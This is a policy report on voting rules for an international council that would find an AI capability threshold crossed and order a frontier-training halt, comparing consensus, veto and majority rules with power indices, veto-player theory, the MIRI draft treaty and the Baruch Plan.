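# Voting Rules for Deciding That an AI Capability Threshold Has Been Crossed

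## What the states would vote on, and the rules they could use

Some proposals for an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would stop the training of the most advanced AI systems once those systems reach a stated level of ability, called a capability trigger here. The member states, or a council of them, would have to decide formally that a system had reached the trigger. This report calls that decision a finding, and the stop to frontier AI training that follows a halt. No international body has the power to make a finding today. If governments create one, its voting rule will determine how fast it can act and which states can block it. The frontier states, whose developers build the most capable systems, have the most to lose from a halt. They are currently the United States and China.

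### From capability trigger to halt

Suppose the agreement's trigger is an AI system that enables people with no training in biology to make a biological weapon. A developer in one of the frontier states finishes a new model, and inspectors test it with a randomised trial. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), the researcher Luca Righetti has suggested such trials because policymakers and the public would find the results hard to dismiss. Eighty untrained volunteers attempt a harmless task that stands in for making the weapon, forty with the model's help and forty without. Five of those with the model succeed, compared with one of those without it.

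The developer's government points out that, if the model had made no difference, at least five of the six successes would still fall in the model's group by chance about one time in ten. Other governments reply that they wrote the trigger to catch a fivefold difference like this one. The council then votes on the finding. If it passes, developers in every member state stop their frontier training runs. Otherwise, training continues.

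States would hardly need to vote on a trigger that inspectors could simply measure. Most of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed come close to that, because they regulate AI by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The thresholds they list for stricter oversight range from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Compute is easy to count but only loosely related to danger, and as algorithms improve, developers need less of it to reach the same capability, so someone has to keep revising the threshold. A capability trigger is based on the dangerous abilities themselves, but deciding whether a model has them takes judgement, because small changes in the wording of a test can change its result, and a model that can answer questions about biology may still be no help to a would-be weapon maker.

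Money and power give each government a reason to interpret an ambiguous test result in its own favour. A halt would idle the leading developers in the frontier states, while most other members would give up little and would share in whatever safety it brought. States could hand the decision to experts instead. Scholefield and colleagues propose something similar, in which a network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test AI models, would have authority to pause development. The experts would still need a rule for cases on which they disagreed.

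### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a joint statement launched by Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, is the closest a group of governments has come to asking for such a body. The Finnish president's office published it on 21 September. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before releasing a model, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

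That last phrase leaves open who decides that a system has crossed a threshold, and the signatories name no voting rule. They do not mention a halt either. The states would meet, and later negotiations would settle what they could do then. The statement also creates no agency and specifies no thresholds, as Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

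Reports differ on how many countries signed. The list at launch has 22 names, including both the president and the prime minister of Finland and the president of the European Commission, so it represents 20 states and the Commission. The Finnish president's office, in *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), also counted 22 leaders from 20 countries, and The Straits Times, in *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, gave the same total by listing Singapore, the EU and 19 others. A day after the launch, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported 21 countries plus the Commission. Another state may have joined overnight, or Finland may have been counted twice.

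No one disputes that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign at launch (The Jakarta Post, *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens*, 2026). Two days earlier, President Trump had vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry.

The statement stayed open for other leaders to endorse. Leaders from 31 countries have since taken part in an online follow-up meeting, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*, and experts from interested states are now to discuss possible international mechanisms. Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026) dates the meeting to 28 October. The 31 countries are participants and not necessarily signatories. Romania's foreign minister attended, for example, although Romania is not on the September list.

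France then started its own initiative, the Paris Call, which President Macron's office announced on 9 November. Seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, promised to disclose known risks and to plan ways of shutting their models down. Libnanews, in *International security of the AI* (2026), found no timetable or sanctions in the announcement, and the French group CeSIA complained that the text lacks means of enforcement, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. Britain and Japan, both missing from the September list, took part in the Paris meeting, and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to make AI a leading priority of his country's G20 presidency in 2027. The commitments reported from Paris concern what companies test and disclose, and include no procedure for states to order a halt.

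### The rules and their default outcomes

A model council with 15 members, the same number as the UN Security Council, makes the rules easier to compare. Only two members, A and B, are frontier states. When inspectors report on a system built in A, A is the examined state.

The rules differ most in their default outcome, which is what happens if the members reach no decision. A deadlock leaves developers free to train under some rules and triggers the halt under others.

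| Rule | How the council decides on a finding | Default outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | The finding passes only if no member present formally objects. | Training continues. |
| Veto | One member with this power can defeat the finding alone, however many others support it. | Training continues. |
| Qualified majority | The finding needs a set share of votes above one half, such as two thirds (10 of 15), sometimes with a second condition such as population. | Training continues. |
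| Weighted voting | Members cast different numbers of votes, set by a criterion such as contributions, and the finding needs a set share of the total. | Training continues. |
| Reverse consensus | A proposed finding stands unless every member agrees to reject it. | The halt begins. |
| Reversed qualified majority | A proposed finding stands unless a qualified majority rejects it. | The halt begins. |

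A simple majority, 8 of the 15, is the lowest ordinary threshold, and it too lets training continue if the vote fails. Strict unanimity requires every member to vote yes. Consensus is slightly looser because a doubtful government can let a decision through by staying silent. Some bodies use a silence procedure, in which a proposal takes effect unless a member objects before a deadline, so a single objection would prevent a halt.

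International organisations already use most of these rules. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) lists NATO as deciding by unanimity. Security Council decisions need nine of the fifteen votes and the agreement of the permanent members. The Council of the European Union generally requires the support of 55% of the member states, together holding 65% of the Union's population. The International Monetary Fund weights votes by a formula based on the size of each economy. Changes to its founding agreement need 85% of the votes, so the United States can block them alone. Reverse consensus is rarer, but the World Trade Organization uses it to adopt the rulings of its dispute panels.

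Suppose the model council splits nine to six in favor of a finding against A's system, with A, B and four others opposed. The same votes produce different outcomes under different rules. The finding fails under consensus, or if A or B has a veto. It passes under a simple majority but falls one vote short under a two-thirds rule, because six members are enough to form a blocking minority, the smallest group whose opposition can defeat a decision. If A and B each held 20% of the votes and the other 13 members shared the remaining 60% equally, the nine supporters would have about 42% of the votes, less than even a simple majority. Under reverse consensus the finding stands, and would stand with only one supporter. It also stands under a reversed two-thirds majority, because rejecting it takes ten votes and only six members oppose it.

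The effect of the reversed rules depends heavily on who may propose a finding. If any member could, a single government could start a halt under reverse consensus, so that rule makes sense only if a body such as an inspectorate or an expert panel screens proposals first.

Writers also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who drafted a treaty to prohibit dangerous AI, want developers to supply evidence that a model is safe. Requiring ten council votes to start a halt would put the burden on policymakers, as Righetti expects, while requiring ten votes to prevent a halt would be closer to what Miotti and Wasil want.

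### The price of a higher bar

The standard way to think about the height of the bar comes from the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They asked which voting rule a person would choose before knowing what the votes would be about. Let *k* be the number of yes votes that a decision needs in a group of *n* members. Each member then faces two costs:

- *E(k)*, the external cost, is the loss the member expects from decisions that others pass against its wishes. It falls as *k* rises, and at *k = n* it reaches zero, because the member can then block anything.
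- *D(k)*, the decision cost, is the time and bargaining that agreement takes. It rises with *k*, and steeply towards the end, where each of the last few members can hold out for a price.

The best *k* for a member is the one that minimises *E(k) + D(k)*. One half has no special status in this calculation, and members whose *E* and *D* differ will want different rules.

Eric Posner and Alan Sykes applied the same reasoning to international organisations in 2014. As Forethought summarises their argument, a stricter rule raises decision costs but lowers "exploitation costs", because the majority can override fewer states. In the model council, a halt passed over A's objection could be among the most expensive decisions that any international body has imposed on it, so *E(k)* stays high for A until it can block, and A will want consensus or a veto. A member with no frontier developers loses little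 from a halt. It worries about the decision cost of haggling for months while a possibly dangerous system stays in training, so it prefers a low *k*, and no single value suits both kinds of member.

The calculation also omits the harm from failing to act. Unanimity brings *E(k)* to zero only because *E(k)* counts just the harm from decisions. If A's developers train a dangerous system and the council fails to act, the other 14 members bear a risk they never agreed to, and their right to block decisions does not protect them from it. One answer is to use reversed rules, which change the default outcome. Posner and Sykes do not include the default outcome among the five dimensions they use to compare voting systems. Those are the weighting of votes, the strength of the rule, separate approval by blocs of similar states, the scope of the body's authority, and the use of different rules for different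 kinds of decision.

### Which organisations choose which rule

Posner and Sykes predict that states will accept voting rules that require smaller majorities when they have similar interests or put a high value on the future. One likely reason for the second prediction is that a government that expects many more votes can accept losing one because it may win the next. On an AI council, A and B would have little chance to make up for a loss, because the council might only ever make a few findings, and almost every one would burden those two states the most. On this theory, the council's members would choose a strict rule, one that requires a large majority.

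Daniel Blake and Autumn Payton assembled data on about 300 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. Smaller organisations and those concerned with security were more likely to use unanimity, while the founders' level of democracy made no significant difference. A Forethought overview gives rough shares for the whole post-war period of 45% for majority voting, 35% for unanimity and 20% for weighted voting. These figures are imprecise, partly because many organisations use several rules, depending on the body and the issue. The overview is also a self-described rough note that took about 20 hours, and much of its information came from conversations with language models.

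The precedents lean towards unanimity for a council of 15 that can stop the training of frontier AI, because it is small and its work is close to security. An older precedent, the technical unions of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, favours majority voting. The unions adopted it early because their powers were narrow and their experts accepted losing a vote more readily than diplomats did. Similar experts could judge whether a model has passed a test, but in making that finding the council would also be deciding whether to shut down another country's leading industry, which is not a question for such experts.

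The shares show which rules founding governments were willing to sign up to, which matters for a body that needs the United States and China as members. They don't measure how well the rules worked afterwards. On that question, Forethought cites a survey in which people who work at international organisations rated their organisations as worse at solving problems if decisions there required consensus.

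## How to measure who can pass and who can block a finding

Each of the model council's 15 members can vote yes or no, which makes 2<sup>15</sup>, or 32,768, possible splits. Voting theorists compare rules by counting the splits that pass a proposal and the splits in which one member's vote decides the result. They can do this without knowing what any member wants, but critics object to the counts because they ignore those preferences. Veto-player theory starts from the members' preferences instead.

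### Coleman's power to act

The sociologist James Coleman, in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968), proposed a measure of how easily a body can make any decision at all. Let *n* be the number of members and *w* the number of splits in which a proposal passes. Then:

power to act = *w* / 2<sup>*n*</sup>

This is the probability that a proposal passes if every member votes by coin toss. For the model council, the denominator is always 32,768, so only *w* changes from rule to rule.

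Under consensus, with silence counted as a yes, a finding passes only in the split with 15 yes votes, so the power to act is 1 in 32,768. Under a simple majority, it passes in exactly half of the splits, because reversing every vote turns each passing split into a failing one.

On a 15-member panel, a two-thirds rule needs at least ten yes votes. There are 3,003 ways to choose ten yes voters, 1,365 ways to choose eleven, 455 for twelve, 105 for thirteen, 15 for fourteen and one for all 15. A finding therefore passes in 4,944 of the 32,768 possible yes/no splits, or 15.1%.

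If a finding needs nine votes, including those of both A and B, at least seven of the other 13 members must also vote yes. Those 13 can vote in 8,192 ways, and because 13 is odd, exactly half of those ways (4,096) contain seven or more yes votes. The finding therefore passes in 12.5% of the 32,768 ways all 15 members can vote.

Under reverse consensus, the finding stands unless all 15 members reject it, so the power to act is 32,767/32,768. In *The use of Coleman's power indices*, the economist Dennis Leech (2002) repeats Coleman's example of a fire alarm that anyone in the building can set off, which has the same arithmetic. Under a reversed two-thirds rule, it takes at least ten votes to reject the finding, so it stands in 27,824 of the 32,768 possible splits, or 84.9%.

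Coleman's measure also shows how much each veto reduces a group's power to act. A nine-vote rule with no vetoes passes 30.4% of the splits. Giving A a veto lowers the figure to 19.8%, and giving B one as well lowers it to 12.5%. The UN Security Council, with the same nine-vote threshold but five vetoes, has a power to act of 2.6%. Before its enlargement in 1965, it had 11 members and needed seven votes, so its power to act was 2.8%. Coleman judged the original Council nearly immobilised and the enlarged one weaker still. In practice, a permanent member can abstain without blocking a resolution, so the Council can act more easily than these figures suggest.

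The percentages assume that each member is equally likely to vote yes or no. Leech explains that this assumption represents each member's right to vote either way, not a prediction of its vote. The percentages therefore do not forecast real votes. For example, a consensus body would not need 32,768 attempts to agree on something.

### Swings and the Banzhaf index

Coleman's power to act describes the whole council. To measure one member's power, theorists count its swings, the combinations of the other members' votes in which its own vote decides the result. The other 14 members of the model council can vote in 2<sup>14</sup>, or 16,384, ways. If *s* is the number of swings:

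Banzhaf index = *s* / 2<sup>*n* − 1</sup>

The Banzhaf index is named after John Banzhaf, who published it in 1965. Felsenthal and Machover (2000) point out in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power* that the statistician Lionel Penrose had published essentially the same measure in 1946 and that almost nobody noticed.

Under a simple majority, A's vote decides the result when exactly seven of the other 14 members vote yes. This happens in 3,432 of the 16,384 possible combinations of their votes, so the index is 20.9% for A and every other member. Under the two-thirds rule, a member's vote decides the result when exactly nine of the others vote yes, and the index falls to 12.2%.

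The nine-vote rule with two vetoes gives A and B more power than the other 13 members. A has a swing whenever B and at least seven of the 13 non-frontier members are in favour, which happens in 4,096 combinations, or 25% of the total. A non-frontier member has a swing only when A, B and exactly six of the other 12 are in favour, which happens in 924 combinations, so its index is 5.6%.

The index cannot separate consensus from reverse consensus. Under either rule, each member has a single swing. With consensus it comes when the other 14 are all in favour, and the member can stop the finding. With reverse consensus it comes when the other 14 are all against, and the member can force the finding through. Coleman had two further measures that tell these situations apart:

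power to prevent action = *s* / *w*

power to initiate action = *s* / (2<sup>*n*</sup> − *w*)

A member's power to block a finding is the share of passing vote splits that it could have stopped by withholding its vote. Its power to pass a finding is the share of failing splits that it could have turned into passing ones by adding its vote.

| Rule | Power to act | Member | Banzhaf index | Power to prevent | Power to initiate |
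|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 0.003% | Any | 0.006% | 100% | 0.003% |
| Nine votes, with vetoes for A and B | 12.5% | A or B | 25.0% | 100% | 14.3% |
| | | Any other | 5.6% | 22.6% | 3.2% |
| Two thirds (10 votes) | 15.1% | Any | 12.2% | 40.5% | 7.2% |
| Simple majority (8 votes) | 50% | Any | 20.9% | 20.9% | 20.9% |
| Reversed two thirds | 84.9% | Any | 12.2% | 7.2% | 40.5% |
| Reverse consensus | 99.997% | Any | 0.006% | 0.003% | 100% |

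The columns are mathematically related. Leech shows that a member's Banzhaf index is twice the product of its power to prevent action and the body's power to act. For the two-thirds rule, 2 × 40.5% × 15.1% gives 12.2%. Some writers concluded from this that Coleman's measures add nothing to Banzhaf's. Leech disagrees because, outside a simple majority, the power to prevent and the power to initiate can differ widely, and the Banzhaf index combines them into one number.

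An AI council would need the separate numbers, because rules that let it act about equally often can differ greatly in who can block a finding. If every member voted by coin toss, the council would act 15.1% of the time under the two-thirds rule and 12.5% of the time under the nine-vote rule with two vetoes. But switching from the veto rule to the two-thirds rule would cut A's power to prevent a finding from 100% to 40.5% and raise an ordinary member's from 22.6% to 40.5%.

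A veto also gives its holder only limited control over what the council does. A can block every finding, but its power to initiate one is only 14.3%, because it still needs B and seven others. Similarly, Leech notes that the United States can block certain important decisions at the International Monetary Fund but cannot pass them alone.

### The Shapley-Shubik index

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed their index in 1954. They imagined the members joining a coalition one at a time in random order. The member whose arrival first gives the coalition enough votes to win is the pivot, and a member's index is the share of all possible orders in which it is the pivot. If a member has a swing when a particular group of *k* others has already joined, the number of orders in which exactly that group comes first is *k*!(*n* − *k* − 1)!, so:

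Shapley-Shubik index = sum of *k*!(*n* − *k* − 1)! / *n*! over all the member's swings

The Banzhaf index counts the same swings but weights them equally, as *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026) explains in a review of both indices.

Under the nine-vote rule with two vetoes, if A and B are both among the first eight members to join, the coalition has both vetoes but only eight votes. The ninth member to join is then the pivot, and it must be one of the 13 non-frontier members. The chance that A is in the first eight is 8/15, and the chance that B is there too is then 7/14, so the chance of both is 4/15, or 26.7%. The 13 members share that equally, so each has about a 2.1% chance of being the pivot.

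In all other orders, at least one of A and B joins in ninth place or later. Whichever of the two joins later is the pivot, because the coalition already has at least eight votes and needs only that member's vote. These orders make up 11/15 of the total, so A and B are each the pivot in about 36.7% of all orders, roughly 18 times as often as an ordinary member.

The same reasoning applies to the Security Council. An elected member can be the pivot only if all five permanent members are among the first eight to join, which happens in 56 out of 3,003 cases. The ten elected members therefore share about 1.9% of the power, less than 0.2% each, while each permanent member has about 19.6%. *Is it me, or is "Veto" starting to sound really good*, an article on the popular mathematics site Gonit Sora, puts the ratio between a permanent and an elected member at about 105 to 1. Before 1965 it was about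 91 to 1. Enlargement raised the elected members' total share from 1.3% but divided it among more members.

A's 36.7% is almost double the 19.6% of a permanent member of the Security Council, although A's veto is no stronger. This is because the index always adds up to 100%, so five veto holders have to divide what two would otherwise share. For the same reason, the index gives each member of the model council 1/15, or 6.7%, under any rule that treats them all alike, including consensus, a simple majority and reverse consensus, although these rules lead to opposite results on most proposals. *The Coleman-Shapley-Index* addresses this with an index whose values add up to the body's power to act instead of to 100%. On that scale, each of the 15 members would have about 3.3% under a simple majority and 1.0% under the two-thirds rule.

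The Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices also give different sizes for the gap between A and an ordinary member. When the Banzhaf figures are rescaled to add up to 100%, A has 20.3% and an ordinary member 4.6%, a ratio of about 4 to 1, compared with 18 to 1 for Shapley-Shubik. Felsenthal and Machover trace the difference to two ideas of power. The Banzhaf index measures influence, the chance that a member's vote changes the outcome. The Shapley-Shubik index measures a member's expected share of a prize that the winners divide among themselves, like coalition parties dividing ministries.

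Coleman had made a similar criticism, arguing that most collective decisions are actions whose consequences for each member are already fixed, so there are no gains to bargain over. A halt looks like such an action, because it would stop A's developers whichever way A voted, and a state that voted no would share in the added safety. The measures of influence therefore suit a finding better than Shapley-Shubik does, unless governments start trading their votes for money or favours, which would give them something to bargain over. The story about members joining in random order adds little support for Shapley-Shubik. Felsenthal and Machover do not find it a convincing account of how coalitions form, and Shapley and Shubik themselves called it a "convenient conceptual device".

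### Veto players

A's power to prevent a finding is 100% whether its government fears a halt or would welcome one. The political scientist George Tsebelis built a theory that accounts for these preferences. His *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. The alternatives that can replace the status quo form its winset. Little can change when the winset is small, and the status quo stays in place if it is empty.

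In the model council, the status quo is that training continues. Suppose the council can choose how long a halt would last, and the options lie on a line that starts at zero months. Each member has a preferred length and prefers options closer to it. A member whose ideal is a three-month halt prefers any halt shorter than six months to no halt, because zero and six are equally far from three.

Under the nine-vote rule with two vetoes, A and B are both veto players. The rule also requires seven of the other 13 members to agree. If those 13 members' preferences lie on a line, at least seven will agree whenever the middle member does. Call that member M, and suppose it wants six months.

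| A's preferred halt | B's preferred halt | M's preferred halt | Halts that can replace continued training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 0 months | 6 months | None |
| 0 months | 3 months | 6 months | None |
| 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | Less than 2 months |
| 2 months | 3 months | 6 months | Less than 4 months |

In the first case, A and B both prefer to continue training, so no halt is possible. If only one of them lost its veto, the other would still block a halt.

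In the second case, only A, the leader, wants to continue. B is behind and might like a short halt to keep A from pulling further ahead. A still accepts no halt, so B's change of mind has no effect. B's veto also has no effect, because B lies between A and M, and any halt that suits both of them also suits B. Tsebelis calls a veto player in this position "absorbed". Unlike in the first case, removing A's veto would matter a great deal, since B and M would both accept any halt of less than six months. Whether taking away an examined state's vote helps therefore depends partly on what its rival wants.

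In the last two cases, A's preferred halt drops from two months to one, farther from what the others want, and the range of possible halts shrinks from under four months to under two. Adding veto players also shrinks the range. If the 13 non-frontier members decided alone by a majority, they could agree on any halt under 12 months. Giving B a veto would cut that to under six months, and also giving A a veto, if it wants one month, would cut it to under two.

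If the agreement fixes the length of the halt in advance, the council can only vote yes or no. If A wants a one-month halt, it would then veto a fixed six-month halt, even though it would have accepted six weeks. A council that can adjust the length to fit the case may be able to make findings that a council bound to a fixed length could not.

The member or body that makes the proposal also has an advantage. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) shows that a proposer who can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer will choose its preferred point in the winset. In the third case, an inspectorate that wanted the longest possible halt could get almost two months if it made the proposal, while A would propose one month.

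Tsebelis extends the theory to bodies that decide by vote. A higher threshold shrinks the winset, and so does a member that opposes every proposal, because the required votes must then come from the other members. If A and B always vote no, the two-thirds rule requires ten of the remaining 13 members, or 77%, and a simple majority requires eight, or 62%. The threshold in the treaty would therefore understate how much agreement a finding needed among the states willing to consider one.

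His main international example is the European Union. Until the Single European Act of 1987, its governments mostly decided by unanimity, which made each of them a veto player. Afterwards they used qualified majority voting, passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market within five years. The new voting rule may not fully explain this, because the Act also committed the governments to building the single market, which would have made agreement easier under any rule.

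Tsebelis notes that "default solution" would be a more general term than "status quo", and under reverse consensus the default is to halt training. All 15 members must agree to reject the halt, so each is a veto player over letting training continue. If even one member prefers the halt to every alternative, the halt stands. Tsebelis takes no side on whether such stability is good, since people who like the default will want it to be hard to change.

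### The dispute over what the indices show

Garrett and Tsebelis (1999), in *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?*, argued that power indices either ignore what governments want or account for it with methods that give unstable and misleading results. They added that no index can capture strategic factors such as the advantage of setting the agenda.

If A and B on the model council always vote no, and each of the other 13 members independently has a 90% chance of voting yes, a finding passes about 97% of the time under the two-thirds rule and never passes under the nine-vote rule with two vetoes. Yet Coleman's power to act is 15.1% for the first rule and 12.5% for the second, so by that measure alone they look nearly interchangeable. His power to prevent does reflect the difference between the rules, but not how likely A and B are to use their vetoes.

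Real votes would not be independent either, because a convincing inspection report would push most governments towards yes at once. In a second article, *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices*, Garrett and Tsebelis objected to treating every possible state of the world as equally likely, because the results then depend on how one divides up the possibilities. For example, if the 16 possible totals of yes votes, from zero to 15, were equally likely instead of the 32,768 splits, consensus would pass one finding in 16 instead of one in 32,768, and the two-thirds rule would pass 37.5% instead of 15.1%. The nine-vote rule with two vetoes would rise to 28.3%, while a simple majority would stay at 50%. The four rules keep their order, so the ranking seems more reliable than the percentages.

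Felsenthal and Machover reply that the indices are meant to leave preferences out. An index measures the rule as an "empty shell", without regard to who will be voting. They think people writing a constitution should judge rules this way because governments and alliances change. Britain and Spain, for instance, may disagree sharply about fishing but largely agree on the next question. Coleman was more modest about his own analysis, saying that it cannot predict behaviour but is a useful input for those who try to.

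Theorists can account for some agenda-setting by combining simple voting bodies into more complicated ones. Suppose a panel of five experts must approve a proposed finding by majority before the council sees it. The panel approves the finding in half of the possible combinations of its members' votes, so the whole system's power to act under reverse consensus falls from nearly 100% to about 50%. The calculation includes the panel's ability to block a proposal, but not its skill in wording one.

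Felsenthal and Machover also examined a "strategic" index that three other contributors to the debate had designed to meet the objection about preferences. It compares the average distance between outcomes and what a member wants with the same distance for someone who has no vote. Felsenthal and Machover proved that this index equals the Banzhaf index multiplied by a constant if one assumes nothing about members' preferences, so that every position is equally likely and the space of positions is perfectly symmetrical. They took this as support for using the Banzhaf index as a baseline and adding information about preferences to it. Choosing that information is difficult because the results depend heavily on it.

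Other indices account for preferences by giving coalitions different weights. Guillermo Owen and Shapley proposed one in 1989 that gives more weight to coalitions of members with similar ideologies, and *Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices* (2026) develops a general family of indices that weight coalitions by how cohesive they are. For an AI council, such an index would give little weight to a coalition that included only one of A and B if the two usually voted together.

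The argument for ignoring preferences is stronger for the European Union than for an AI council. EU ministers vote on many subjects, whereas almost every finding by the council would burden A and B most, so an analysis that ignored preferences would miss the most predictable fact about the council's politics. The veil of ignorance is more realistic over a longer period, because a country that has no frontier developers today could have the leading one in ten years. If the treaty gave vetoes to A and B by name, they would keep them even after the leading developers were elsewhere.

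## The case for consensus or a veto for the leading AI states

In June 1945, the four governments that had called the UN's founding conference explained to the other delegations why the permanent members of the Security Council needed a veto. They wrote that those members would carry the main responsibility for keeping the peace and could not be expected to act on a decision they had not agreed to. Many smaller states objected. Senator Tom Connally of the US delegation replied that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but would also have to report that they had torn up the Charter. He ripped up a copy in front of them as he spoke.

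The argument for requiring consensus on an AI council, or for giving frontier states a veto, is that only the American and Chinese governments can make their own developers stop training. If the council passes a finding over either government's objection and that government ignores it, its country's data centres keep running and the states that obey fall further behind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

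Supporters add that neither A nor B would join a body that could outvote it on this subject. In September, neither signed the Call for Control, which asks for much less than a halt. A treaty without them would cover almost none of the systems it was written for, so supporters believe there would realistically be no council unless A and B could block its decisions.

Supporters of a veto can also argue that it does little to reduce safety, because a leading state's government won't use it if it believes the danger is real and will ignore the finding anyway if it doesn't. But a government that is divided or unsure might vote against a finding and then obey it, because its courts and officials take treaty obligations seriously or because its trading partners would retaliate. In that case the veto decides whether a halt happens, so the more likely this case is, the weaker the argument.

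### The two-member council in the MIRI draft

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which thinks that anyone who builds a superhuman AI with present methods will most likely cause a catastrophe. They published their draft treaty in November 2025, and a conference version appeared in July 2026 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026). The draft would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, slightly less than developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025.

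An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. All its "proactive" decisions would need consensus, so a proposed change would fail if the two disagreed. A technical body under the Council would track chips, monitor training and propose new limits, but either member could veto the body's decisions. The Council could invite other states to its debates without giving them a vote.

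Scher and colleagues propose this design because no agreement would be viable without both countries, and because a council with few members can change the rules quickly. They expect that other powerful states may join the Council, but leave governments to negotiate which ones. Each new veto would make agreement harder. Coleman's power to act falls from one in four for a council of two to one in 32 for a council of five.

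The draft limits training compute and contains no capability trigger. The effect of a disagreement between the two states therefore depends on what they disagree about:

| Decision | Who decides | Result if the United States and China disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Exempting a run from the 10<sup>24</sup> limit | The technical body, subject to either state's veto | The run stays banned. |
| Starting a run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations | American and Chinese inspectors, who must both approve | The run does not start. |
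| Pausing an approved run that shows worrying capabilities | The technical body, subject to either state's veto | The run continues. |
| Lowering the limits permanently | The Council, by consensus | The old limits stay. |

In the first two rows, a veto keeps a restriction in place, because the two governments would have accepted the ban when they signed the treaty and either could then stop the other from loosening it. Under a capability trigger, training is legal until the council makes a finding, so the same veto would let training continue. The pause order in the third row is the closest the draft comes to a finding, and a veto there also lets training continue. MIRI's draft is therefore evidence of how one might design a council that the United States and China could accept, but its voting rule cannot simply be copied into a treaty that relies on capability findings.

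Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capabilities. They chose to limit compute instead because they want to prevent dangerous systems from being built, and no one can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. A council that waits for test results would act only after the model is trained and its owner knows what it can do.

The last row shows how a veto could weaken even a compute ban. The draft cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run just under the limit two years from now would match the capability of one nine times as large today. The draft restricts AI research to slow this down. In an emergency, its Director-General could also lower the limits for 30 days, but after that either state could use its veto to let the old limits return.

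The Council approves challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites, and according to MIRI's *Summary* it may also arbitrate disputes and confirm violations. If the consensus rule applies to these decisions, the United States or China could block a ruling against itself.

The draft partly makes up for this by letting states act without the Council. The United States and China would use their own intelligence services to monitor each other, and states with credible evidence that someone was building superintelligence could impose sanctions or, as a last resort, carry out targeted cyber or military attacks. A's veto would therefore not protect it from B. But this arrangement works best between two states of similar strength. It offers little to the other 13 members of the model council, and it makes a deadlock more dangerous, because B's remaining options include attacking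 A's data centres.

Neither government has adopted the proposal, which says the political will for it does not yet exist. Its choice of rule is still informative. The proposal calls for a halt that could last decades, which is a strong reason to make restrictions easy to pass, yet it concludes that both frontier states need a veto.

### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet refusal

In 1946, the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, argued against allowing vetoes in the enforcement of atomic controls. On 14 June, its representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, the financier Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all atomic activity with military potential and inspect the rest. Violators would face swift punishment, with "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". The veto would remain for everything else. Once the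 controls worked, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

Baruch had added the punishment clause himself. His plan drew on a report by a State Department committee under Dean Acheson. The committee's advisers, led by David Lilienthal, had concentrated on early warning, so that if a country seized the authority's plants, the others would know long before it had a bomb. Acheson considered the clause on the veto useless. He argued that punishing a great power would mean war, and that no voting rule would determine whether other countries were willing to fight. Baruch thought that a treaty that did not guarantee punishment would give its members a false sense of security.

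Five days later, Andrei Gromyko responded for the Soviet Union by proposing a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require their destruction within three months. He refused any change to the veto. The Soviet government saw unanimity among the great powers as a condition of the whole UN system. The Soviet bloc held only two of the Commission's 12 seats, those of the Soviet Union and Poland, and Soviet officials expected any majority to side with the United States. They also objected that foreign ownership and inspection would extend deep into the Soviet economy, and that the United States would keep its bombs until it was satisfied that all other countries were complying.

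The Commission approved the plan's main principles in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In June 1948, the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution endorsing the Commission's work, and in August 1949 it tested its own bomb.

The ten-to-none vote did nothing to restrain the Soviet programme, which supports the claim that a finding means little to a great power that rejects it. The evidence that the veto clause sank the plan is weaker. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and he might have refused any treaty that stopped it. Late in 1946, his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, accepted that the veto need not apply to the inspectors' daily work as long as the Security Council decided on punishments. The talks still failed over ownership, inspection and the order in which the two sides would disarm.

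The episode also shows that the leading state does not always want a veto. The United States was ahead in 1946 and offered to give up its veto because it expected to be in the majority. A and B could not count on being in the majority in an AI council whose findings would mostly affect them. Molotov's concession suggests one compromise, in which a majority decides whether a system has reached the trigger and a veto applies only to the halt. The council could then record the danger even if a state vetoed the halt.

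### How permanent members have used the Security Council veto

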